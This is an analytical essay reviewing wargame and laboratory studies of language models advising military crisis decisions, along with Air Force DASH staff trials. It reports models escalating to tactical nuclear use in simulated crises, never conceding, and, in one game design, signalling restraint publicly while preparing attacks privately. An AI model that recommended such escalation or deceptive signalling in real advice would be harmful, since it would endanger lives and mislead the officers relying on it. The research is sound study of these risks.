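# Designing realistic studies of language models as advisers in military crisis decisions

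## What have crisis studies of language models tested so far?

A wargame is a structured exercise in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict and then see the consequences. Governments and armed forces use wargames to train officers and to examine situations with few historical precedents or, as with war between nuclear powers, none. The players usually take the part of leaders, commanders or advisers. During play, the organisers give them new information and events, called injects. An umpire, a panel or a computer program decides the results of the players' moves, which is called adjudication. A magazine correspondent who watched officers at the US Army War College in 1914 thought the word "game" misleading, because the officers took part "to get results and experience, to profit by the very mistakes made" (quoted in the college's online journal, War Room, 2026). Wargames sometimes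 influence policy. The European Leadership Network, in *Play to prevent* (2025), credits the American game Proud Prophet of 1983, which ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, with helping to move US policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. Escalation here means any step that raises the intensity or scope of a conflict.

In a crisis, a commander or political leader usually relies on a staff, the group of officers and officials who gather information, prepare options and give advice. Much of what the staff produces consists of courses of action, which are candidate plans that the commander can accept, amend or reject. If foreign vessels crowd a warship, for instance, the staff might propose keeping the ship in place under orders to fire only if fired upon, or withdrawing it while diplomats protest. The commander makes the choice, but the staff has already shaped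 it by deciding which plans and evidence to present.

Language models, programs that learn from large bodies of writing to produce text on request, can summarise reports, draft briefings and orders, and list options with arguments for and against each. In 2023 the Pentagon tested five of them for military planning in a simulated conflict. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) quotes an Air Force colonel on the project who thought the armed forces could deploy one "in the very near term". By February 2026, according to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), defence ministries and intelligence agencies worldwide were exploring such support, from pattern recognition in intelligence analysis to scenario planning for contingencies. The Army War College uses language models to write detailed scenarios for a wargame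 in which students practise building campaigns, according to War Room.

In all these uses, a person can discard what the model writes. A model adviser is a language model that a staff can consult but that has no authority to act. The best-known crisis experiments tested models in a different role.

### Models in the place of states

Rivera and colleagues distinguished between language models that advise human decision-makers on foreign policy and models with the authority to act on their own. They considered the advisory role more likely for the time being and apparently safer, since a human would still oversee the model. But they noted that people given more information than they can absorb may come to carry out the model's proposals with almost no deliberation, so that the model effectively makes the decisions. Their experiments tested only models that act without any human oversight.

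The simulation had eight fictional nations, named after colours, with short histories loosely based on those of real countries. Some wanted to change the international order and others to preserve it. One language model ran all eight nations in each simulation. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation received an account of events so far, wrote down its private reasoning in under 250 words, and chose up to three actions from a menu of 27 that ranged from trade negotiations to a nuclear strike. It could also send any number of messages. A separate model described the consequences, and all the moves became public at the same time. The researchers tested five models in three starting scenarios (neutral, after an invasion and after a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

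To compare the runs, the researchers sorted the actions into six classes of severity and gave class *x* the weight 2^*x* − 4. De-escalation therefore counts −2, an action that keeps the status quo 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60. A nation's escalation score for a day is the sum of the weights of its actions, and the researchers averaged the scores of the eight nations. Five acts of non-violent escalation add as much to the score as one act of nuclear escalation, so the average can rise a long way without any violence.

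Scores rose at the outset for every model, and no model in any opening showed statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. GPT-3.5's score rose the most, from 10.15 to 26.02 in the neutral opening. Nuclear use was much rarer and depended heavily on the model. In the neutral opening, it made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions and none of GPT-4's. The share was about 7% for GPT-4-Base, a version without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. The researchers called their work a proof of concept and warned that the wording of the prompts probably affected the models' behaviour. All five models date from 2023 or earlier, so the numbers are out of date, but the method is still in use. Models take the place of governments and choose from a ladder of actions, and researchers measure how far they escalate.

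Payne, a scholar at King's College London, used the same basic method with newer models and a more demanding game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played in pairs as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The crises ranged from tests of an alliance to threats against a regime's survival, and 12 of the games had a fixed deadline.

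Every turn had three stages. In the reflection stage, the model assessed the situation, its own abilities and the opponent's credibility. In the forecast stage, it predicted the opponent's next action and stated its confidence. In the decision stage, it chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ, so a model could announce restraint while preparing an attack. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out strategic nuclear war, which Payne had adapted from the escalation ladder of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. The models saw descriptions of the options but no numbers. Occasionally, the program replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one to simulate an accident or an unauthorised act, and only the side whose action had been replaced was informed.

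Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, put the share of games with tactical nuclear use at 95%, the figure that made headlines, and the share with strategic nuclear threats at 76%. Tactical use means using nuclear weapons on the battlefield, short of an all-out strategic exchange. A game counts towards the 95% if either side uses nuclear weapons this way, so the rates for single models are lower. Payne reports 86% for Claude, 79% for Gemini and 64% for GPT-5.2. All-out nuclear war was rare, and according to Payne only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule pushed already extreme choices to the top of the ladder.

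Two other results are more relevant to how such a model might behave as an adviser. No model chose any of the menu's eight options for concession or surrender in any game, even when it was losing badly. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne points out that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so his data cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. Even so, a defence ministry that had tested this model only in exercises without deadlines would have underestimated how likely it was to use tactical nuclear weapons.

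The forecasts are the part of Payne's data closest to staff work, since military staffs routinely estimate an opponent's next move. In open-ended games, Claude's forecasts missed the opponent's actual move by an average of 85 points on a ladder that tops out at 1,000. Under deadlines, the models sometimes identified the warning signs correctly but still predicted restraint. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, forecast no such strike, and lost to one on that turn. Because no officer read Gemini's assessment, the game doesn't show whether an experienced one would have given more weight to the warning or trusted the forecast and relaxed.

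The 95% figure may not apply beyond Payne's own game. Semafor, in *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026), noted that his scenarios were extreme, with regimes often facing a first strike or annihilation, and that he had not used the companies' top-tier models. Every game also produced a winner, 86% of them by knockout, and a contest like that gives players little reason to settle. The figure describes three models in one demanding game and is not an estimate of how often a model adviser would recommend nuclear use to a real staff.

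### Models in the place of experts

Unlike the other two experiments, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) included human players. In its game, a US carrier strike group meets many small Chinese maritime militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The human players, from the armed forces, government, the intelligence community and universities, acted as National Security Council officials. They had a briefing, a reader on military capabilities, and three priorities from the president in order of importance: protect the lives of American service members, limit damage to the strike group, and avoid escalating the crisis with China.

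The game had two moves. In the first, each team recommended a response and set the rules for using a new weapon with AI functions. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and how well its crew had trained. In the second move, the president had used the weapon in fully automatic mode, regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire had caused Chinese casualties. The team then had to plan for a China that either sought to escalate or wanted to keep the status quo, which was also varied randomly. There were 21 possible actions across both moves.

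For the comparison, the researchers gave a language model the same materials, along with descriptions of six imaginary players. For each move, they had it write a team discussion of about 1,050 words before stating the team's choices. They simulated 80 games for each version of the setup. The human and simulated teams played separately and never saw one another's answers.

Lamparth and colleagues compared how often human teams and simulated teams chose each of 21 actions. They found no statistically significant difference on 13 actions for GPT-3.5 and on 8 for GPT-4, but with only 21 human teams in the sample, the study may have missed real differences. Where differences did appear, the simulated teams were more willing to escalate in the first move, while the second move showed no clear pattern. GPT-3.5 tended to let the new weapon fire automatically, whereas GPT-4 tended to restrict it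 to automated targeting.

The simulated discussions were poor because the players seldom disagreed and hardly responded to one another, which the researchers called "farcical harmony". The choices also did not change significantly when the researchers described all the players as strict pacifists or all of them as aggressive sociopaths. More recent models may well write better arguments, but a method that produces much the same decisions from pacifists and sociopaths cannot replace a group of officers with different careers and temperaments.

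Sources give two sample sizes for this study because the figures come from different stages of the project. The October 2024 conference paper reports 107 experts in 21 teams and tests GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A later version reports 214 experts, adds GPT-4o, and reaches the same main conclusions.

Of the three experiments, this one is closest to staff work, because its human players were advisers who made recommendations to a president. But it tests the model as a replacement for the whole team, and the researchers ask how closely its output resembles the team's. That resemblance does not predict how a staff would behave if it kept its job and gained a model adviser. A model whose recommendations match those of most experts might still mislead a staff if it disagrees specifically in the cases where the staff is unsure and inclined to listen.

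### The dispute over games without people

Panda, who studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Reddie, a wargaming specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, object to how commentators have interpreted experiments such as Payne's. They argue that analysts use wargames because there is little or no real-world evidence on how people make decisions in a nuclear crisis. A wargame puts people under some of the conditions of such a crisis and records their judgment. Much of its value lies in learning how and why the players reached a decision, which they explain in the debrief afterwards. Panda and Reddie consider it a category error to call a game between models a wargame, because this turns a method for studying human thinking into a search for the best move. Such games provide data about language models but reveal little about a nuclear crisis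 that humans would control.

Panda and Reddie also doubt that the escalation should surprise anyone. The published literature on nuclear strategy focuses on threats, resolve and commitment, and says much less about how to accept a defeat or end a war early. States publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on adversaries believing them, while the more doubtful discussions are private and probably never reach a model's training data. Rivera and colleagues made a similar guess about the literature two years earlier. Neither team has tested the explanation, and Panda and Reddie acknowledge how uncertain any reasoning about a model's internal weighting is.

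Cohen (2026) goes further in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, arguing that even a model that mirrored human decision-making would fail to capture how odd people are. The results for the pacifists and sociopaths in the Taiwan Strait game support her claim, at least for the models of 2024.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, an essay in War on the Rocks, League and Dawson (2026) agree with Panda and Reddie that games among models reveal far more about the models than about how humans would fight, but they draw a different conclusion. In their view, the identity of the decision-maker is changing, and it is plausible that human-AI teams will make strategic decisions that humans alone make now. If so, wargames should study how a model answers strategic questions and how far the rest of the team adopts its answers. They would therefore redefine wargaming as a method for studying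 the cognition of decision-makers, whereas Panda and Reddie define it as a method for studying human cognition. League and Dawson ran a few games among models, which turned nuclear only after they ordered one side to settle a border dispute on its own terms, and they remain unsure what drives the escalation. They also warn against mistaking repetition for accuracy, because a thousand runs of one model measure that model precisely, bias included, and only a comparison with something outside the model can expose the bias.

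Much of this disagreement is about the word "wargame", and the two pairs are fairly close on substance. Panda and Reddie themselves suggest that models could sit beside human players and help them think through an adversary's likely responses, with the human decision-maker still the unit of analysis. League and Dawson want to study the resulting team of humans and models. Both proposals put people in the game. Model-only experiments supply just one of the two quantities that matter for advice, which is what the model tends to recommend. The other is uptake, the probability that a staff adopts the recommendation when it would otherwise have decided for itself. Suppose that in 40 crises out of 100 a model recommends a harsher course than the staff would have chosen alone. With an uptake of 10% its advice changes four decisions, and with an uptake of 70% it changes 28. Payne's method could help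 estimate the 40, but not the uptake.

### The comparison that is missing

Other organisations have already put people and models into the same game. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes a wargame the institute ran with NATO defence attachés in November 2025. The model played the adversary and was built to simulate, at a basic level, how a state decides. Such games can teach a good deal about how officers respond to a machine opponent, but the officers do not take advice from the model.

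An American intelligence project comes closer to testing models as advisers to human decision-makers. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes unclassified games that simulate future intelligence work, in which participants use a selected set of AI assistants to support their analysis and decisions. The games are meant to let officers try new tools where mistakes do no harm. Measuring the assistants' effect would also require a comparison group of similar officers who work through the same problem without them.

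None of the experiments by Rivera, Payne and Lamparth compared human teams with and without a model adviser. Rivera and Payne had no human players. Lamparth and colleagues had human teams without an adviser, which could serve as the unassisted half of that comparison, but they compared them with simulated teams. No person in any of the three studies read a model's recommendation and then decided what to do with it.

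The results from staffs with a model adviser can't be interpreted without unassisted staffs for comparison, because games themselves distort behaviour. League and Dawson note that games give players a strong bias towards action that runs contrary to reality, and Panda and Reddie remark that players in wargames, too, tend to overstate the willingness to use nuclear weapons. If a staff with a model adviser chose to strike, an observer who had watched only assisted staffs could not tell whether the advice, the scenario or the officers' own eagerness to act had produced the choice. Unassisted staffs that face the same scenario with the same time and information are subject to the same distortions, so a difference between the two groups that is too large to be due to chance would point to the adviser.

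## How do individuals use machine advice in military decisions?

Most published evidence on whether people follow machine advice on military tasks comes from experiments in which one person at a time receives the advice. People can rely on it too much or too little. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, so a staff prone to it would carry out a model adviser's mistakes. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is as good as or better than one's own judgment, so an averse staff would gain little from a good adviser.

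People have died both when operators relied too heavily on a machine and when they rejected correct information from it. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, partly blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

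Governments have paid more attention to automation bias. A political declaration on military AI, endorsed by nearly 60 countries as of October 2024, urges states to train personnel to reduce it, and Kahn and colleagues note a similar emphasis in UN talks on autonomous weapons. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) objects that legal and ethical scholars often assume soldiers will approve a machine's targets without question. In his view, they overlook research suggesting that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high.

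### Identifying aircraft

The largest of these experiments had 9,000 participants, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Horowitz and Kahn used representative samples of adults, except in China and Russia, where they sampled only urban adults. Participants decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer and could not see the whole aircraft clearly.

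After answering, participants usually saw a recommendation and could change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether it was right. They also varied whether the source was described as having undergone "extensive testing and training" or as still being in testing. In a control condition, participants received no recommendation and kept their original answers.

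Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice, but they probably adopted advice that differed from their original answer more often than that. If the advice was right about half the time, as the random assignment implies, it agreed with the participant's original answer in about half the rounds, so they had no reason to change it. If almost all the changes followed a disagreement, participants changed their answers in roughly 45% of disagreements.

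Participants' reliance on AI depended on what they already knew about it. Horowitz and Kahn built an index of AI background from quiz answers, programming experience, use of AI applications and general exposure to AI. The estimated probability of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

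The drop in switching at the top of the AI background scale is based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to almost 0.9, and only 25 answered both quiz questions correctly. The researchers also measured background without assigning it, so the curve does not show that a course on AI would change a person's behavior. A lower switching rate is not necessarily an improvement either, since some of the advice was right. Participants who had done poorly during practice provide better evidence that knowledge helps. When AI advice changed their answers, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% among those with the least AI background to nearly 70% among those with the most.

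Difficulty and self-confidence also affected how often participants switched their answers after AI advice. Harder rounds raised switching by 3.5 percentage points, and describing the algorithm as well tested raised it by 1.7 points (standard error 0.4 for both). Participants who had got every practice round right switched in 18% of rounds with AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who had got none right. Human advice had similar effects. An analyst changed more answers than an algorithm when both were well tested, but fewer when the analyst was still in training and the algorithm still in testing. Much of what looks like trust in machines may therefore be a general willingness to take advice.

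In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 members of the public in the 2022 nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

The main comparison covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see that the advice was wrong by checking the aircraft against a guide. The estimated probability of following wrong AI advice was 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). These estimates adjust for differences in age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI.

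Kahn and colleagues think that education and training probably explain the gap, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers at one American institution and took part three years after the public, when AI tools were more familiar. Neither AI background nor practice scores predicted who followed wrong advice once the analysis controlled for group. The study therefore gives designers good reason to expect officers in training to differ from civilians, but does not identify which part of their education to copy.

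The cadets also paid more attention to how the adviser was described. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when it was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public switched at almost the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). The overall switching rates in the paper's summary tables are about twice as high as those in its text, so the contrast between the groups is more informative than the exact percentages. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. The response was sensible given the label, but the label did not indicate how accurate the advice was in this experiment, because the researchers set accuracy independently of it.

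The paper's figures on algorithm aversion are harder to use. It reports aversion in 44% of the cadets' rounds and 45% of the public's, far above its raw rates of automation bias (3.9% and 9.0%). These percentages appear to be shares of all easy rounds with AI advice, since 236 cadets playing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce about 524 such rounds, and the analysis contains 516. They would then include rounds in which the advice matched the participant's already correct answer, and keeping that answer is not aversion. A study of aversion should count only cases where good advice contradicts the person's own judgment.

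### A false nuclear warning

The aircraft task has a visible right answer and no consequences beyond that answer. Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* summarises an undergraduate thesis that used a task much closer to a crisis. Its 113 participants worked through five fictional confrontations between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 1 minute 45 seconds to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the probability that North Korea would launch a nuclear attack, and decide whether to strike preemptively.

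After each of the first four scenarios, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One group worked without an AI aid. The other two also read a risk assessment that supposedly came from a language model trained on military and nuclear security material, but Tao controlled its content. The aid was reliable in all four scenarios for one of these groups, while for the other it failed once by giving an unreasonably high risk in a plainly safe scenario.

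In the fifth scenario, which was the test, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the aid put the probability of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a preemptive strike. Among participants whose aid had always been reliable, 31.4% launched the strike, compared with 9.1% of those who had seen the aid fail and 8.8% of those without an aid.

Those percentages are based on very few launches: 11 among 35 participants with the reliable aid, 3 among 34 without an aid, and 4 among 44 who had seen a failure. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of the reliable aid runs from about 5 to 41 percentage points. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that the advice increased launches, but it gives a poor estimate of the size of the increase. If the estimates are correct and the advice stopped nobody from launching, about a quarter of the people who would otherwise have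 held back followed the recommendation.

The effect of the single failure is the most useful result for training, and it agrees with older research. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People might therefore scrutinize a better model adviser less on the rare occasions when it is wrong. But Tao's final scenario tested only a false alarm, so a participant who had begun to ignore the aid would have done as well as one who had learned to check it, but would also have ignored a true warning. An exercise that shows officers a model's failures has to include later cases in which the model is right, or it may replace automation bias with aversion without anyone noticing.

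Most of Tao's participants were not people who would handle such a warning. About 68% reported no significant relevant expertise, and 9% had a military affiliation. Tao also points out that the experiment had no group with a human adviser, so participants might have followed a credible analyst just as readily. Real decision-makers could be more careful because the stakes are real, or they could rely on the aid more because they are under stress, have had months of good experience with it, and face thousands of indicators that no one could read in time.

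Tao gave the same survey to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times for each condition. Without the aid, neither model launched in the final scenario. With the reliable aid, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs and GPT-4 in four. The models are old and the samples tiny, but the results give some reason to doubt that a staff could guard against one model's error just by showing its output to another.

### Soldiers who discounted the machine

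Military participants in Australia and Israel were much less inclined to defer. The Australian Army Journal article *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and controlled a remote weapon with a mouse. In each clip, an unknown person approached or passed friendly soldiers, sometimes carrying a gun and sometimes a camera or phone. The trainees could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

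Some clips had no labels. Others had boxes and captions that imitated object-recognition software, and these were sometimes correct and sometimes wrong. The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the correct decision, in either of two series of clips or at either of two levels of video quality. Trainees' decisions did depend on what the person was carrying. In the first series, they were much more likely to make the wrong decision when the person held a camera instead of a rifle (estimated effect −1.72, standard error 0.18).

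The lack of a significant effect does not show that the effect is small. In the sharper version of the second series, the estimate for correct labels was 0.44 with a standard error of 0.39, which is compatible with either no benefit or a considerable one. That series was also easy. If the analysis used the usual logistic model, its estimates imply that trainees decided correctly about 95% of the time on an average clip, so correct labels had little room to help.

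The trainees may have ignored the labels. Dobos and colleagues suggest that some may have dismissed them because they knew from the briefing that the labels could be wrong. They add that people often prefer what they can see for themselves to information from an unfamiliar system. The shooting decisions alone don't show whether a trainee read a label and rejected it or never looked at it. A study of a model adviser would have the same problem unless it recorded what the staff asked, opened and read. Also, unlike Tao's aid, which recommended an action, the labels named objects and left the decision to the trainee.

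A much larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), appeared online in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI system for choosing targets. The experiments found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. Adding explanations to the system reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate its recommendations more thoughtfully.

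Shereshevsky describes what appears to be the same research, which he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. More detailed information eliminated the gap. Neither the abstract nor his essay gives the size of the gap, and Shereshevsky urges caution because this is a single study with clear limitations.

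The Israeli result is compatible with Tao's because the two studies made different comparisons. Tao compared people who had an AI aid with people who had no advice, and found that the advice moved some of them towards a strike. The Israeli researchers compared machine intelligence with human intelligence, and found that soldiers acted more readily on the human kind. The same officer might be more likely to strike after reading a model's recommendation than after reading nothing, and more likely still after hearing that recommendation from a colleague. The Israeli finding therefore offers only limited reassurance about giving AI advice to a staff that would otherwise have had none.

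### From one person to a staff

A search in October 2026 found no experiment on how a crisis staff uses a language model's advice, though unpublished or classified ones may exist. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes testing of AI tools for military staffs in the US Air Force, and Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes testing at the US Army Command and General Staff College. The controlled experiments described here all measured individuals' decisions.

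Their results make it hard to defend the common shortcut of applying a single uptake rate from the literature to a staff. The rate changed with the difficulty of the task, people's confidence in their own ability, and whether they had seen the adviser fail. It probably also depends on military education and on how much harm a decision could do. A study that recruits cadets because they are easy to find may therefore misjudge how experienced officers would behave, and Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with mid- and late-career officers. The time participants spend with the adviser beforehand also matters. Tao's participants had only four encounters with their aid before the test, while a staff that had used a model every day for a year would have seen far more of its successes and failures.

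Individual error rates also do not translate directly into a rate for a group. Suppose five officers each have an 8.3% chance of following a wrong recommendation, the cadets' estimated rate, and their mistakes are independent. If one officer's mistake is enough to put the recommendation into the commander's briefing, the risk is about 35%. If the staff adopts the recommendation only when all five officers accept it, the risk is close to zero. In practice, officers discuss the problem and defer to rank, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, and experiments on individuals cannot show which figure is closer to the truth. Kahn and colleagues also warn that procedures telling personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants could cause harm even if no individual were biased, and they suggest testing this with teams.

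Staff work also exposes people to what psychologists call errors of omission, in which users fail to act because an automated system gave no alert. These experiments barely touched such errors, and the aircraft task could not detect them because participants without a recommendation had no chance to revise their answers. In a crisis, a staff might never consider opening a private channel to the adversary because the model did not list it among the courses of action. A study that looked only for wrong recommendations would miss this error, since the staff would not have accepted any bad advice.

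Finally, the advisers in the aircraft and nuclear experiments delivered fixed messages. But a staff can question a language model, ask it for the case against its recommendation, or rephrase a request until it agrees with what the staff already wanted to do. Such an exchange might expose a weak recommendation or make it more convincing. The Israeli experiments suggest that more detail makes soldiers more willing to act on a machine's information, and language models can supply almost unlimited detail. Experiments with fixed messages cannot show whether officers can still tell good recommendations from bad ones after such an exchange.

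## What have military trials of staffs with AI tools found?

The US armed forces have given AI tools to groups of officers as well as to individuals. The largest series of trials with public results is the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, which held three events in 2025 and has continued in 2026. Most participants are air battle managers, who track aircraft during a fight and direct weapons, sensors and refuelling. They resemble a staff because they work in crews and prepare options for a commander, but they plan single missions in minutes. The Air Force has not named the companies involved and has said little about how their tools work, so it is often unclear whether a tool was a language model. Two American staff colleges, which teach planning to mid-career officers, ran smaller trials that certainly used language models.

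### The first two DASH events

The 805th Combat Training Squadron, a unit that tests command technology, hosts DASH in Las Vegas. For each event in 2025, the organisers picked one function from the Transformational Model, a scheme that divides the command of a battle into 52 decisions. Over about two weeks, software teams write tools for that function while battle managers test them and suggest changes.

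DASH 1, in April 2025, was about deciding which actions towards something on the battlefield, such as a strike, a rescue or a delivery of supplies, are possible, permissible and desirable. Four companies and one military team wrote software for a group of American and Canadian battle managers. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account by an Air Force public affairs writer, reports that the battle managers first worked through a combat scenario with their existing tools and training, and then through a similar but not identical one with the new software. DASH 1 therefore compared people with and without an AI tool, which the games between models did not do.

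With the software, the average decision time was about a seventh of what it was without it. The other published results describe the software's output, not how the crew used it. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the unassisted humans and generated three times as many valid solutions. Breaking Defense reported the first of these two results as a doubling of the number of problems that humans could address, which is a different claim. On accuracy, the project's head said only that machine errors were "on par with human error".

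Everyone in DASH 1 worked unassisted first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or an easier second scenario. Practice alone is unlikely to cut decision time to a seventh, but it makes the exact figure unreliable. Breaking Defense describes the tools as AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without being prompted. Many agents run on language models, but neither account specifies whether these did.

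DASH 2, in July 2025, covered a narrower job, choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an already identified target. Six companies and a military team watched crews work without machine help before writing their tools. The final demonstrations compared human-only crews with crews that had the software. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the organisers measured speed, quantity and quality, and that the Air Force Research Laboratory collected data on the operators' performance and workload. She gives figures for the software but none for the assisted crews' final choices.

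The best-known numbers come from Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he recalled that the software generated ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while the operators generated three in 16 minutes. He added that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, it might pair a target with a weapon that relies on an infrared sensor when cloud would block the sensor. Claude blamed some of these mistakes on the short development time and expected later versions to account for factors like cloud cover.

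Other officials gave different figures. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Col. John Ohlund, who had taken over the project, said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. A battle manager told the same reporter that the unassisted process took about ten minutes. Going from 16 minutes to eight seconds is a 120-fold increase in speed, and going from three options to ten is only about a threefold increase. The officials may have been describing different tools, runs or stages of the task. In all the accounts, the software was much faster and produced more options, but the Air Force has not published the definitions needed to tell by how much.

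Ohlund also said that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in one hour. That rate looks more like that of conventional search software than of a language model writing out plans, though this is unclear from the accounts. With about 300 options per problem, an officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to review the options for a single problem, longer than the 45-minute simulations in which the crews tested the tools. In practice, the crew would look at the top of the list and ignore the rest, so the software's ranking would matter far more than the number of options.

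The tools ranked their options, often with reasons, and DefenseScoop reports that the reasons gave battle managers more confidence. None of these accounts gives the share of cases in which a crew took the top option, or the share of bad options that a crew caught. Those two figures would have come close to measuring uptake and automation bias in a working crew. Ohlund said that about 70% of the recommendations from one company's tool were valid, so a crew that always followed them would have been wrong about 30% of the time. Ohlund also said that a single fix would have raised the valid share above 90%.

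The event also suggested a benefit that experiments with fixed advice could hardly detect. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a sensor in space might do the job without putting a crew at risk. A tool that lists options from other services could correct that habit, and a good one might help staffs miss fewer options than they do without software.

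### The 97% result

The task in DASH 3, held in September 2025, was more complicated. Participants had to build whole courses of action, combining a main action with the refuelling, air defence suppression, intelligence and other support it needed. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Six companies and a military team again supplied the software, and the operators came from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom.

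Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that AI tools generated courses of action in under a minute, and 97% of those from the best tool were viable and tactically valid. Human operators typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard. These figures support a claim that AI tools outperform human planners, but they do not show whether staffs with AI tools outperform staffs without them.

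Henley gives no number of crews or plans and no confidence intervals, and a search in October 2026 found no technical report that does. If the evaluators marked each plan as viable or not and the Air Force rounded to whole percentages, the best tool must have produced at least 29 plans, because no smaller number can yield 97%. By the same reasoning, the humans must have produced at least 21. Even with those minimum numbers, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 83% to 99% for the tool and from about 28% to 68% for the humans.

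The gap is therefore probably too large to be due to chance in a small sample. But the calculation treats every plan as independent, and plans from the same crew usually share strengths and weaknesses. If only three or four crews wrote all the human plans, one weak crew could have lowered the figure a lot.

The comparison is also uneven because it sets the best tool against typical human performance. Picking the best tool after seeing the results tends to overstate its ability, since luck can raise the top score. If seven tools each produced 29 plans and were all right 70% of the time, the highest score would average a little over 80%. Luck alone is unlikely to produce a score of 97%, but a fair test would compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. The Air Force has not published the average tool's score or the best crew's.

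Ohlund listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave the operators problems beyond their normal training, involving space, cyber and naval forces, and an hour to solve them. Most knew mainly air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also worked with unclassified approximations of their usual networks and data. Humans and software received the same briefing package of about 20 pages, but under pressure the humans often forgot or misremembered what they had read.

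Neither the humans nor the software had trained for these problems, so the humans' lack of training does not by itself make the test unfair. But the company behind the 97% tool had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance in the briefing package for its software, so the tool's score partly reflects human work. In a crisis, reports arrive late and contradict one another, and a staff may have no engineers to prepare them for the model.

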